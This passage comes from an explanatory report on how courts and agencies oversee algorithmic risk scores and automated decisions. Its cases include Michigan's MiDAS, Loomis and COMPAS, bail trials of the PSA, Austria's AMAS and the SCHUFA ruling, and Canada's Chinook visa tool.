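The reasons for the reversals are more informative than the rate. In May 2017, partway through the review, the agency published its reasons for reversing cases with staff involvement in a release titled *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 cases, or 47.5%.

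| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged quarterly wages | 72% |
| The agency reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| The claimant had not been overpaid | 5% |
| An appeals body had sent the case back | 0.5% |

Averaging was agency practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it. An investigator who followed that practice would have confirmed the software's mistake even after reading the file carefully. Knowing the reason for the flag would have helped only if the investigator also questioned averaging itself. Investigators could have caught other errors. A fraud finding requires an overpayment, but 5% of the reversed findings had none. In another 15%, contacting the claimant was enough to change the result, although some of these people may have been impossible to reach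 the first time.

The division between the two groups is also less exact than the percentages suggest. In May the agency counted about 28,000 cases with "some level of staff involvement," but in August it counted 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. The May count may have included cases in which an employee did very little.

Since August 2015 the agency has required trained staff to decide every fraud case, but this did not immediately repair the earlier damage. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) describes a woman whose benefits the agency was still reducing by nearly $300 every two weeks to recover a supposed debt of almost $2,600, even though it had cleared her of fraud.

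### Court rulings and compensation

The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, after promising at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud. The data protection authority fined the tax authority that December, partly for using nationality in the model. In 2024 a parliamentary inquiry blamed all three branches of government, including the courts, for treatment of citizens that the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision* calls "inhumane and unjust".

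Recognised victims can receive compensation even if their troubles began with the model. As of December 2024, the government had not decided whether being selected by the model should itself entitle people to compensation. No later decision appears to be public.

Michigan's unemployment agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Claimants also brought a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, for the harm done by the false accusations. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited it to people from whom the state had first taken money, such as wages or a tax refund, on or after 9 March 2015. That excluded most of the period when MiDAS decided cases alone. In July 2022 the court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and a $20 million settlement followed within months, according to MIRS News'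 *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022).

The Court of Claims gave the settlement final approval in January 2024. The State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) scheduled the payments for the first quarter of that year. No later stage of the case appears to be public. FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan unemployment agency will pay $55M to workers under class-action settlement* reports a separate $55 million settlement over money the agency collected from March 2020 onwards.

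The claimants' lawyer told Bridge Michigan that class members would recover more than their full losses (*Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*), but few of the people affected could benefit. The agency had first estimated that MiDAS affected more than 40,000 people. *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, from MIRS News, reports that 8,205 were eligible after the 2019 ruling and that 3,206 of them filed a claim.

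## State v. Loomis and risk scores in American courts

Judges in Wisconsin can see a convicted person's risk score before sentencing, unlike the Dutch benefits officials, who could not see the scores used to select their cases. But the company behind the Wisconsin software keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to use such scores, relying heavily on judges' freedom to disagree with them. Courts have also relied on the presence of a human decision-maker in disputes over Austrian job-seeker scores and Canadian visa refusals.

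### Eric Loomis's sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse County accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea deal, prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

The judge ordered a background report, which included an assessment by COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to produce three risk scores from 1 to 10, for misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three.

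The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge told Loomis that he had been identified through COMPAS as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision.

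### How the court answered the due process objections

Loomis argued that the judge's use of COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure. He could not check whether the score was accurate, because Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret. He also objected that the score described a group of similar offenders rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

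Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, rejected all these arguments for a unanimous court. On secrecy, she noted that the report listed 21 questions with their answers, such as how many times Loomis had been arrested, and that Loomis, who had the same copy as the judge, could have corrected any mistakes.

That safeguard is limited, because checking the answers can expose a wrong arrest count but not a badly chosen weight. An expert witness testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the Supreme Court's result, wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief. Abrahamson cited a study in which four facts (sex, age, age at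 first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

Bradley accepted that COMPAS can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual, and that a sentence determined by the score would raise due process problems. She relied on judges to use their discretion, much as the state's corrections department expects its own staff to disagree with such scores in about 10% of cases. She also held that including sex made the score more accurate and that Loomis had not proved the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him.

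The court also set conditions. Judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It may help them assess whether a person can be supervised safely in the community, but it may not be the determining factor. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any background report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

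- the formula is secret
- the scores are based on group data
- some studies have asked whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk
- nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
- its makers did not design it for sentencing

These limits are hard to apply. A judge who decides that someone cannot be supervised safely in the community will usually send that person to prison, so a score that informs the decision about supervision also influences the decision about prison. In Loomis's case, the judge cited the score when ruling out probation.

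Bradley nevertheless concluded that the judge had given the score "little or no weight". She relied on the judge's statement, made after Loomis had challenged the sentence, that it "would have been exactly the same" without the score. That may well be true, but Loomis had no way to test it. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it, a requirement that a judge can meet simply by writing that the score was considered.

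### Malenchik v. State

Indiana's Supreme Court had approved risk scores six years earlier, with fewer reservations. Anthony Malenchik, aged 20, pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The judge sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended, and twice mentioned his high score on the LSI-R, a questionnaire that probation officers use to estimate someone's risk of reoffending and need for treatment.

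In *Malenchik v. State*, Justice Dickson (2010) upheld the sentence because other evidence independently supported it. He held that scores may inform a judge's decision but not replace it. A high score is not a reason for a longer sentence, though judges may use it to decide how someone serves the sentence, for example on probation or in treatment. The rule applies to low scores too. On the same day, the court took up an appeal by a defendant who wanted a relatively low score to count as a mitigating circumstance (summarised in Indiana Office of Court Services, *J.S. v. State*, 2010).

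The two courts differed mainly in how far they trusted the tools. Dickson found the LSI-R reliable enough for sentencing and encouraged judges to use it. Bradley declined to endorse any of the research on COMPAS and required warnings. Dickson also acknowledged that many LSI-R answers are the probation officer's opinions, such as whether someone has "some room for improvement". A judge who reads both the officer's report and the score may therefore count the same opinion twice, but Dickson did not think this disqualified the score.

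An Indiana appeals court had resisted this approach in 2008, saying that scoring models undercut a judge's duty to tailor the sentence to the individual. Dickson expressly disapproved of that view. Indiana's appeals judges have continued to cite his ruling and its companion. The later cases listed on vLex's *J.S. v. State* (2010) include *Morrell v. State* and, from April 2023, *O'Connor v. State*. Bradley drew on *Malenchik* in *Loomis*. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, published by equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, presents her ruling as permission to keep using the program.

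### The argument from discretion

If discretion is to protect a defendant from an inaccurate score, the argument has to run as follows:

1. The judge can disagree with the score.
2. The judge can tell when to disagree.
3. Therefore, the judge's discretion protects the defendant from a wrong score.

Both courts made clear that judges have the power to disagree with a risk score, but they gave much less support for the idea that judges can tell when they should. Wisconsin's written warnings are meant to help, but they are the same in every case. A judge learns from them that scores can be wrong, but not whether this one is. The students in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulator also knew that their computer made mistakes, and they still followed most of its false instructions.

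Researchers have tested judges' ability mainly on bail decisions, where mistakes are easier to define because a person released before trial either returns to court without a new arrest or does not.

### Randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed with funding from Arnold Ventures, uses a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest, and flags a raised risk of violence. A local formula then turns these into a recommendation. Judges see the nine facts as well as the scores, so the PSA is much more open than COMPAS.

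Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no payment. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data from this trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, describe a similar trial in Utah, where judges decided from written documents alone, without a hearing.

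The table gives shares of all cases. The Utah agreement rates are calculated from the published shares.

| | Dane County | Utah (four counties) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Decision matched the PSA, judge had not seen it | 69.9% | about 42% |
| Decision matched the PSA, judge had seen it | 75.5% | about 48% |
| Judge saw the PSA and required cash bail against its advice | 7.4% | 46.1% |
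| Judge saw the PSA and was more lenient than its advice | 17.1% | 5.6% |

These trials show what judges would have done without the recommendation, which most agreement rates do not. Dane County's judges agreed with the PSA in 75.5% of cases when they saw it, but they would have matched it in about 70% without seeing it, so most of that agreement was not deference. In both Dane County and Utah, showing judges the PSA raised agreement by only about six percentage points. Utah's judges rejected roughly seven in ten recommendations to release someone without cash bail, which is not rubber-stamping.

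When they disagreed with the PSA, judges in Dane County were usually more lenient and judges in Utah harsher. Local formulas differ, but the pattern suggests that many overrides reflected a judge's general view of bail rather than something about the defendant that the score didn't include.

The final results from Dane County were disappointing. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that the PSA changed decisions. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of people in the PSA group and 27% in the other group were involved in new criminal activity, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise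 found that seeing the PSA did not help judges aim cash bail at the right people, and found no sign that it made overrides more accurate.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and bail seems to have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If that estimate is right, even a judge who spotted every wrong score could have prevented little crime by changing the bail decision. Imai and colleagues make a related criticism of risk scores in general. A score estimates what someone will do if released without cash bail, but the judge also needs to know whether cash bail would change that. Some people will be arrested again either way, and for others bail may make things worse.

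According to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, the county planned to provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report of these results.

### How good judges' overrides are

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most direct test of whether judges can tell when to disagree with an algorithm. It covers 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city with its own bail algorithm. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

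Judges who release more people will usually see more of them miss court or get arrested, even if they choose well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. The difference is

ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm),

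where M is the share of released people who miss court or are arrested again. A positive ΔM means that the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate.

Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. The city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and the behavior of those defendants shows roughly how the whole group would behave if released. Angelova and colleagues compared results across judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved.

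On average, judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 24 people for every 1,000 released. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an override rate would not distinguish them. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and a defendant's finances, while the worse judges gave far more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

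A court could not reliably pick out the best judges and reserve discretion for them, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise. The results also depend on new arrests, which reflect where police look for crime as well as who commits it. But the results held up when Angelova and colleagues used other definitions of misconduct, including one that counted only missed court dates.

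Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA automatically would have been less accurate than leaving decisions to Dane County's judges. This appears to contradict Angelova and colleagues' study, but that study examined a different tool and held the release rate fixed. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the PSA's recommendations without adjusting for how many people it would release. In cases decided without the PSA, it would have recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time, while judges imposed it 25.2% of the time. Many of the extra people would not have committed misconduct even without cash bail. Judges may therefore be better than an algorithm at deciding how many people to release but worse at choosing which ones.

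### Recommendations as cover

A judge may also follow a recommendation because it protects against blame. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, stress that the effect of a risk tool depends on how judges use it. Kentucky is a useful test because its judges had risk scores before they received recommendations. The recommendations began in June 2011 and covered only people below a certain score (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023, *Algorithmic Help*).

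Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, emphasises that decisions changed even when the predicted risk had not. The recommendation therefore did more than inform judges about the defendant. One version of Albright's paper suggests that it also reduced judges' liability for mistakes.

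That explanation is an inference from bail decisions, not from judges' own accounts of their motives, but evidence from elections fits it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Releasing someone against the algorithm's advice presumably carries the most political risk for a judge when voters are paying attention, even though defendants are no more dangerous then.

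### Discretion for reasons other than accuracy

Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing for serious crimes is closer to *Loomis* than any use examined in the bail studies. In an early version of their research, Stevenson and Doleac found that people with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones, but judges seemed to use the scores less over time. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. According to the abstract of a talk by Stevenson, published by HDSI (2021), the state had told judges the scores were supposed to reduce the prison population, but there was no net reduction. The abstract also reports racial disparities in the scores.

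Virginia's judges were not necessarily making mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that they departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they were pursuing other aims. The law allows this. Bradley notes that a sentence may serve to punish, deter or rehabilitate as well as to keep a dangerous person away from the public, and a risk score addresses only part of that. A judge can read the score correctly and still give a high-risk shoplifter a short sentence because the crime was minor. Angelova and colleagues make the same distinction. In the city they studied, bail judges could lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct, so accuracy was a fair standard for them, but it would not be at sentencing.

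This is a good reason to let judges depart from scores, but it does not answer Loomis's complaint that his score might be inaccurate and that he had no way to show it. Freedom to pursue mercy or proportionate punishment does not help a judge recognise an inaccurate score, and a judge who wants to protect the public may still give that score weight.

Abrahamson wanted judges who consider a score to explain on the record how relevant the tool is to the case and what its strengths and weaknesses are. The majority required them only to identify other factors that support the sentence. Her rule would have come closer to helping Loomis, because on appeal he could have challenged the judge's reasons for trusting COMPAS, even without seeing the formula.

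## Austrian job-seeker scores and Canadian visa refusals in court

In Eric Loomis's case, nobody disputed that a judge had decided the sentence. Courts in Austria and Canada have faced the more basic question of whether an official or the software made the decision. Austrian judges tried to determine how heavily employment advisers would rely on a score. Canada's Federal Court mostly does not address that question and instead considers whether a visa officer's written reasons fit the evidence.

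### How AMAS sorted job-seekers

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began work in 2016 on AMAS, a program to estimate people's chances of finding work. It ran a pilot from the end of 2018 and planned to make the program compulsory for advisers from January 2021. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, AMAS calculated the probability that a person would be in work for a given number of days within a given period. Its inputs were age group, sex, country group, education, health limitations, caring duties, occupation, earlier career, the regional job market and how long the AMS had been handling the person's case.

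The score put each job-seeker in a group with high, medium or low prospects. The high group had a better than 66% chance of three months' work within seven months, according to Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*. The AMS wanted to place these people quickly and concentrate its help on the medium group. Its reasoning, Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) explain in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*, was that people with good prospects would probably find work on their own and people with very poor ones had little chance even with support. The low group could still use 90–95% of the support measures but not expensive specialist training, according to PPC Land, a marketing industry news site.

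The AMS told the German weekly Jungle World that the program was 85% accurate, meaning it put about 15 in every 100 people in the wrong group. Allhutter (2021), in *Algorithmic Welfare*, reported that newly unemployed women were put in the low group about twice as often as men.

AMAS did not take account of motivation, addiction, debts or housing, and it had only three levels of education, the highest of which was a secondary-school diploma. An adviser who asked about these things had sound reasons to disagree with a score. But one aim of the program, according to *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, was to let caseworkers assess people as quickly as possible and so handle more of them.

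The AMS gave advisers a script for explaining the program to clients in face-to-face meetings. In it, the adviser says that nobody can alter the calculation, but that the adviser's own view always counts for more and can be recorded as an additional classification. Training slides from the AMS (2020) list two cases in which the adviser did not have the final say. An AMS rule fixed the group for some people, such as young people and those with a promised job, and a "Perspektivencheck" (prospects check) could also produce a result different from the adviser's.

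### The 2020 ban and the first ruling

Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS on 16 August 2020, with effect from January 2021 unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. Its main reasons were that no law specifically authorised the AMS to profile job-seekers and that AMAS made automated decisions of the kind Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but it considered the guidelines non-binding and thought some advisers might decide on the score alone.

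The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without human intervention, and found that AMAS was merely a source of information for advisers. Under the guidelines, advisers were to discuss the score with the job-seeker, record any disagreement and then decide.

The authority had also warned that advisers would routinely adopt the scores because the AMS had shortened appointments. The court declined to consider this. In its view, whether the AMS made its staff follow the rules was a separate question from whether the processing was lawful. On that reasoning, an agency can satisfy Article 22 with a written instruction, even if evidence shows that its staff have no time to follow it.

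### The SCHUFA test

The authority appealed, and the case then waited for a judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A complaint against it in October 2018 went from a German regulator to an administrative court in Wiesbaden and, in 2021, to the EU Court of Justice. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, according to Stiftung Datenschutz (2024). The AMS similarly said that its advisers made the decisions.

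The EU court rejected the argument on 7 December 2023. It held that the word "decision" in Article 22 covers calculating a probability, and that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. To judge whether the score affected people seriously enough for Article 22 to apply, the court looked at how banks used it. The Wiesbaden judges had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The court concluded that when a bank draws strongly on a score, the score is itself the decision, even though a bank employee could have granted the loan.

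The judges wanted to close a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, because it would have decided nothing. The bank could not explain the score either, since banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates it. Dutch parents whose benefit applications went to an official faced a similar problem.

Under the first Austrian ruling it was enough that an adviser took part, but after SCHUFA a court must establish how much the score influenced the adviser, which is close to asking who actually made the decision. The EU court set no threshold for this influence. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, points out that the court left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it.

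Two weeks later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied the test to AMAS and overturned the first ruling. In the German case one company calculated the score and a bank used it, whereas the AMS did both, but the Austrian judges still treated the adviser like the bank. The fact that the adviser made the final decision could not resolve the question, because a bank also makes the final decision on a loan. Training and instructions might show that advisers did not rely on AMAS alone, but the score could still determine a job seeker's group.

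Under this judgment, the score is a decision if it largely determines the job-seeker's group. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco read the judgment as classifying AMAS as an automated decision, which is less cautious than its wording. The lower court had made no findings on how advisers would use AMAS or how much weight they would give to other factors, so the case went back for a hearing on those points.

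The judges had accepted that the AMS could lawfully process the data, including health data, but they found nothing in the employment service's statute that permitted automated decisions. If advisers drew strongly on the score, the AMS would have had to find legal authority elsewhere or lose the case. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) restated this test of strong reliance in June 2026, citing the AMAS judgment, in a dispute over credit scores.

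### The ruling of 1 September 2025

The Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS a second time in September 2025. It now held that advisers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". PPC Land reports the safeguards on which the court relied:

- Advisers interviewed each job-seeker before assessing their prospects.
- They were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score where their own assessment differed.
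- The software could not overwrite an adviser's correction.
- Training covered what AMAS left out, such as debts, housing and detailed qualifications.
- Advisers could read an explanation of each classification and ask a designated colleague to check a doubtful one.
- Offices tracked corrections, so managers could step in if an adviser routinely accepted the scores.
- Advisers had to explain their assessment and record any disagreement by the job-seeker, who could complain to an ombudsman in the office.

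Austria's design is better than most of the systems other governments have given their officials. Advisers had extra paperwork when they disagreed with the job-seeker, so keeping a low score over the client's objection took more writing than raising the score. Home Office caseworkers, by contrast, must give reasons when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. Dutch benefits staff never learned why the model had selected an application.

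Most of these safeguards, however, are rules for advisers, and the court needed evidence of how advisers actually behaved. The obvious evidence was how often advisers in the pilot had changed a score. None of the three published summaries, by PPC Land, the EU agency Eurofound and the Austrian news site VOL.AT, mentions such a figure, so there is no sign that the court saw one. PPC Land quotes the judges as finding "no indications" that advisers would treat AMAS as decisive despite the guidelines and controls.

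Figures should have existed, because the pilot ran for well over a year and offices tracked corrections. In its leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (BMASGK, 2019), Austria's social affairs ministry had also promised that an outside research institute would observe how advisers used the program and report regularly. But the ban covered storing AMAS data as well as using it, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete everything connected with the program in autumn 2020. If the deleted material included the record of corrections, the AMS had to delete the best evidence on whether the ban was justified.

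Without that record, the two sides had little evidence. The authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations, but neither such research nor a training course can establish what Austrian advisers did. The SCHUFA judgment repeats a general rule that whoever processes personal data must be able to prove that the processing is lawful. Applied strictly, that rule would have required the AMS to show that advisers departed from scores when they should. A finding of "no indications" requires the AMS to prove much less. The court was, however, judging a nationwide system that had never started, and the AMS had deleted its data because the authority ordered it to.

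The AMS has no plans to revive the program. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said that too much time had passed, that the deletion had destroyed nearly all of an innovation worth about €2.5 million, and that anyone building such a tool today would probably use AI. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as supporting "continued use" of AMAS, but no usable system remained. Another agency that wants to score its clients could reasonably conclude from the ruling that good written procedures will be enough.

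### Poland's override rate

Poland's profiling of the unemployed, which ended in 2019, shows why good written procedures may not be enough. The table compares the Austrian court's findings with what Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska recorded in Poland.

| | Austrian pilot | Polish job centres |
|---|---|---|
| Interview before the result became final | Always | Yes, lasting 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014 |
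| Power to change the result | Yes | Yes, with a written justification |
| What the agency tracked | Corrections, to detect routine acceptance | Every change |
| Route for complaints | Ombudsman in each office | No appeal |
| Results that staff changed | No figure reported | 0.58% |

A court that looked only at whether counsellors held interviews and had the power to decide could have approved the Polish system. The Austrian safeguards were stronger, and advisers may well have used their discretion far more. But if they changed scores as seldom as Polish counsellors did, nearly all of AMAS's mistakes would have gone uncorrected.

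An override rate is more useful for applying the SCHUFA test than for measuring how carefully officials review recommendations. Under the test, a court considers whether the outcome depended on the score, so it does not need to know whether the recommendations were sound. Polish counsellors kept nearly every profile, which closely resembles banks refusing loans "in almost all cases".

Agreement with a recommendation does not prove that it influenced the decision. Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, matched about 70% of the bail recommendations they had never seen, and a Polish counsellor working unaided might also have chosen the same profile for most people. An agency could measure influence cheaply by having advisers record their own classification for a sample of cases before seeing the score, then counting how often they changed it to match the score. The AMS could have done this during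 the pilot, and a court applying SCHUFA could reasonably ask for it.

### What Chinook does

Canadian visa officers use Chinook, a program based on Microsoft Excel that displays information from the immigration ministry's case database in a more convenient form. They use it to review applications for study permits, work permits and visitor visas, and to prepare the reasons for their decisions. Karas and Asadi (2026) report in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* that the ministry maintains Chinook uses no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions.

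If so, Chinook makes no recommendation for officers to follow too readily. They could still rubber-stamp refusals, because an officer who reads a row of extracted facts may never open the study plan or the employer's letter behind them. Standard sentences also let an officer refuse someone without writing anything about that person. The Home Office's form for reviewing ankle tags does the same by supplying the official's reasoning.

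The ministry uses a separate program to sort applications by complexity before an officer sees them. A lawyer obtained a chart of this process through an access-to-information request. Prehar writes in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* that the system appears to approve the eligibility of low-complexity applicants automatically and send the rest to an officer. The chart does not show what makes an application complex. The rulings on Chinook do not deal with this program, although it does more than Chinook to determine who gets a human decision.

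### How the Federal Court reviews refusals

Applicants who challenge a refusal go to the Federal Court for judicial review. Under *Vavilov*, a 2019 Supreme Court judgment, the court asks whether the officer's decision is reasonable, meaning justified, transparent and intelligible in light of the evidence. It separately checks whether the procedure was fair. It does not decide the application again. The table lists the main rulings that mention Chinook.

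| Ruling | Applicant's argument | Court's response |
|---|---|---|
| *Ocran* (2022 FC 175) | The record was incomplete without the Chinook spreadsheets | Dismissed the case on other grounds and left the point open |
| *Haghshenas* (2023 FC 464) | AI had produced the refusal | Held that an officer decided and that the use of AI was irrelevant |
| *Raja* (2023 FC 719) | Chinook prevented a proper assessment | Found no evidence linking Chinook to an error |
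| *Safarian* (2023 FC 775) | Standard sentences made no sense on the facts | Set the refusal aside |
| *Khosravi* (2023 FC 805) | The officer ignored her study plan | Found that the officer had not properly considered it |
| *Mehrara* (2024 FC 1554) | Chinook restricted the officer's discretion, and the reasons ignored the evidence | Set the refusal aside because of the reasons alone |
| *Farshid* (2024 FC 1573) | Chinook decided before the officer opened the file | Called the argument speculative and upheld the refusal |

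In *Haghshenas*, which set the approach, a work permit applicant argued that Chinook had replaced human judgment. Justice Brown accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, but held that a reasonable decision stands "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". He wrote that holding otherwise would "elevate process over substance". According to Prehar, nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook works, and the government did not dispute the applicant's description of it. The leading case on Chinook therefore describes it as AI, although the ministry says it is not.

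Applicants did better once they challenged the officers' reasons. In *Safarian*, Justice Grammond accepted that officers may use standard sentences, but said a court must still be able to see that the officer considered the facts. The reasons in that case were illogical. In *Khosravi*, the same judge said he did not know whether Chinook had caused the officer's failings, but warned that if such a tool gives an officer "a truncated vision of the application", the decision may well be unreasonable.

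*Mehrara* shows that applicants can win on grounds that have little to do with Chinook. The applicant had explained in detail how a Canadian course fitted her education, work and business plans. The officer doubted that it did but didn't say why her evidence was unconvincing, and Justice Battista set the refusal aside for that reason. He did not find that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion, made the process unfair or caused the mistake.

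*Farshid* shows the weakness of this approach. A 26-year-old Iranian with a degree in computer engineering applied to study for a diploma in computer networking in Toronto. The officer refused him in a short note calling the course redundant. The applicant argued that the ministry's own notes showed Chinook deciding before the officer had opened his file. The Federal Court (2024) replied that this "invites speculation" and would not change the court's task. Justice Whyte Nowak then herself reviewed his study plan and a letter from his employer. She found the plan vague and the promised job much like one he had already held, so the officer did not need to mention either document.

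The judge's reading of the evidence is persuasive, but it does not show that the officer read the evidence. A refusal nobody had thought about would pass the same test if the judge could find support for it in the file. Reasonableness review catches careless decisions when the carelessness shows in the reasons. It protects applicants with strong, detailed evidence but does much less for those whose cases are arguable either way, where an attentive officer might have made the most difference.

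The reported rulings may also misrepresent the disputes. Prehar writes that many early challenges to Chinook ended in settlements, and he believes the government picked *Haghshenas* as a test case. If the ministry settled the cases it expected to lose, judges saw fewer of the refusals in which Chinook had caused real harm.

### Proving that the tool mattered

The two countries differ in who has to prove the case. In Austria, a regulator with investigative powers acted on behalf of every job-seeker before the program went nationwide. Each applicant in Canada must challenge her own refusal, usually from abroad, and if she wins, the court sets aside that refusal but leaves the tool unchanged.

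To win a challenge based on Chinook itself, she would have to connect it to a specific legal error, as Karas and Asadi explain. For example, she might show that the officer overlooked important evidence in her application because he or she relied on Chinook's display, which left it out. She has her application and the officer's reasons, but only the ministry knows what appeared on the officer's screen and whether the officer opened the documents.

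The officer's notes in the case database are the place to start. They can show that Chinook was involved, as in *Khosravi*, where the application carried the words "processed with the assistance of Chinook 3+". The order or timing of the notes may suggest when the officer looked at the file, although *Farshid* shows that a court wants stronger evidence. An access-to-information request can produce documents about the ministry's systems, as it did with the chart on sorting. It might also produce a log of who opened which document and when, if the ministry keeps one. Such a log would be the strongest available evidence that an officer had refused an application without reading it.

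Collecting other people's refusals is of limited help to an applicant, because the court already accepts that the same sentences appear "repeatedly" in study permit cases and does not object to them on that ground. She has a better chance if she uses her study plan to answer the likely objections with specific facts. If an officer then refuses her with standard reasons, the court can see that they don't address her evidence, and she can win without proving anything about Chinook.

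The Chinook spreadsheet would be the most direct evidence, since anyone could compare it with the full file and see what the officer had missed. The ministry does not keep these spreadsheets, as it explained in an affidavit in *Ocran*, and the court in that case left open whether the record was deficient without them. In *Mehrara*, Justice Battista held that he could review the refusal without the Chinook material because the reasons were plainly inadequate. But he cautioned that systematically deleting it may not be best practice, particularly where the tool had displayed risk indicators. Applicants in Farshid's position, whose refusals read sensibly enough, need the spreadsheet most, and they have no other way to find out whether an officer considered their case.

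## Contractors' algorithms in Medicare, home care and teacher dismissals

Some American agencies issue decisions that a private company has in effect already made. Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays technology companies to screen requests for certain treatments and pays insurers to administer all coverage for about half its members. Houston officials still made decisions about teachers' jobs, and Arkansas officials about home care, but both relied on outside formulas they could not check.

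### How WISeR screens treatment

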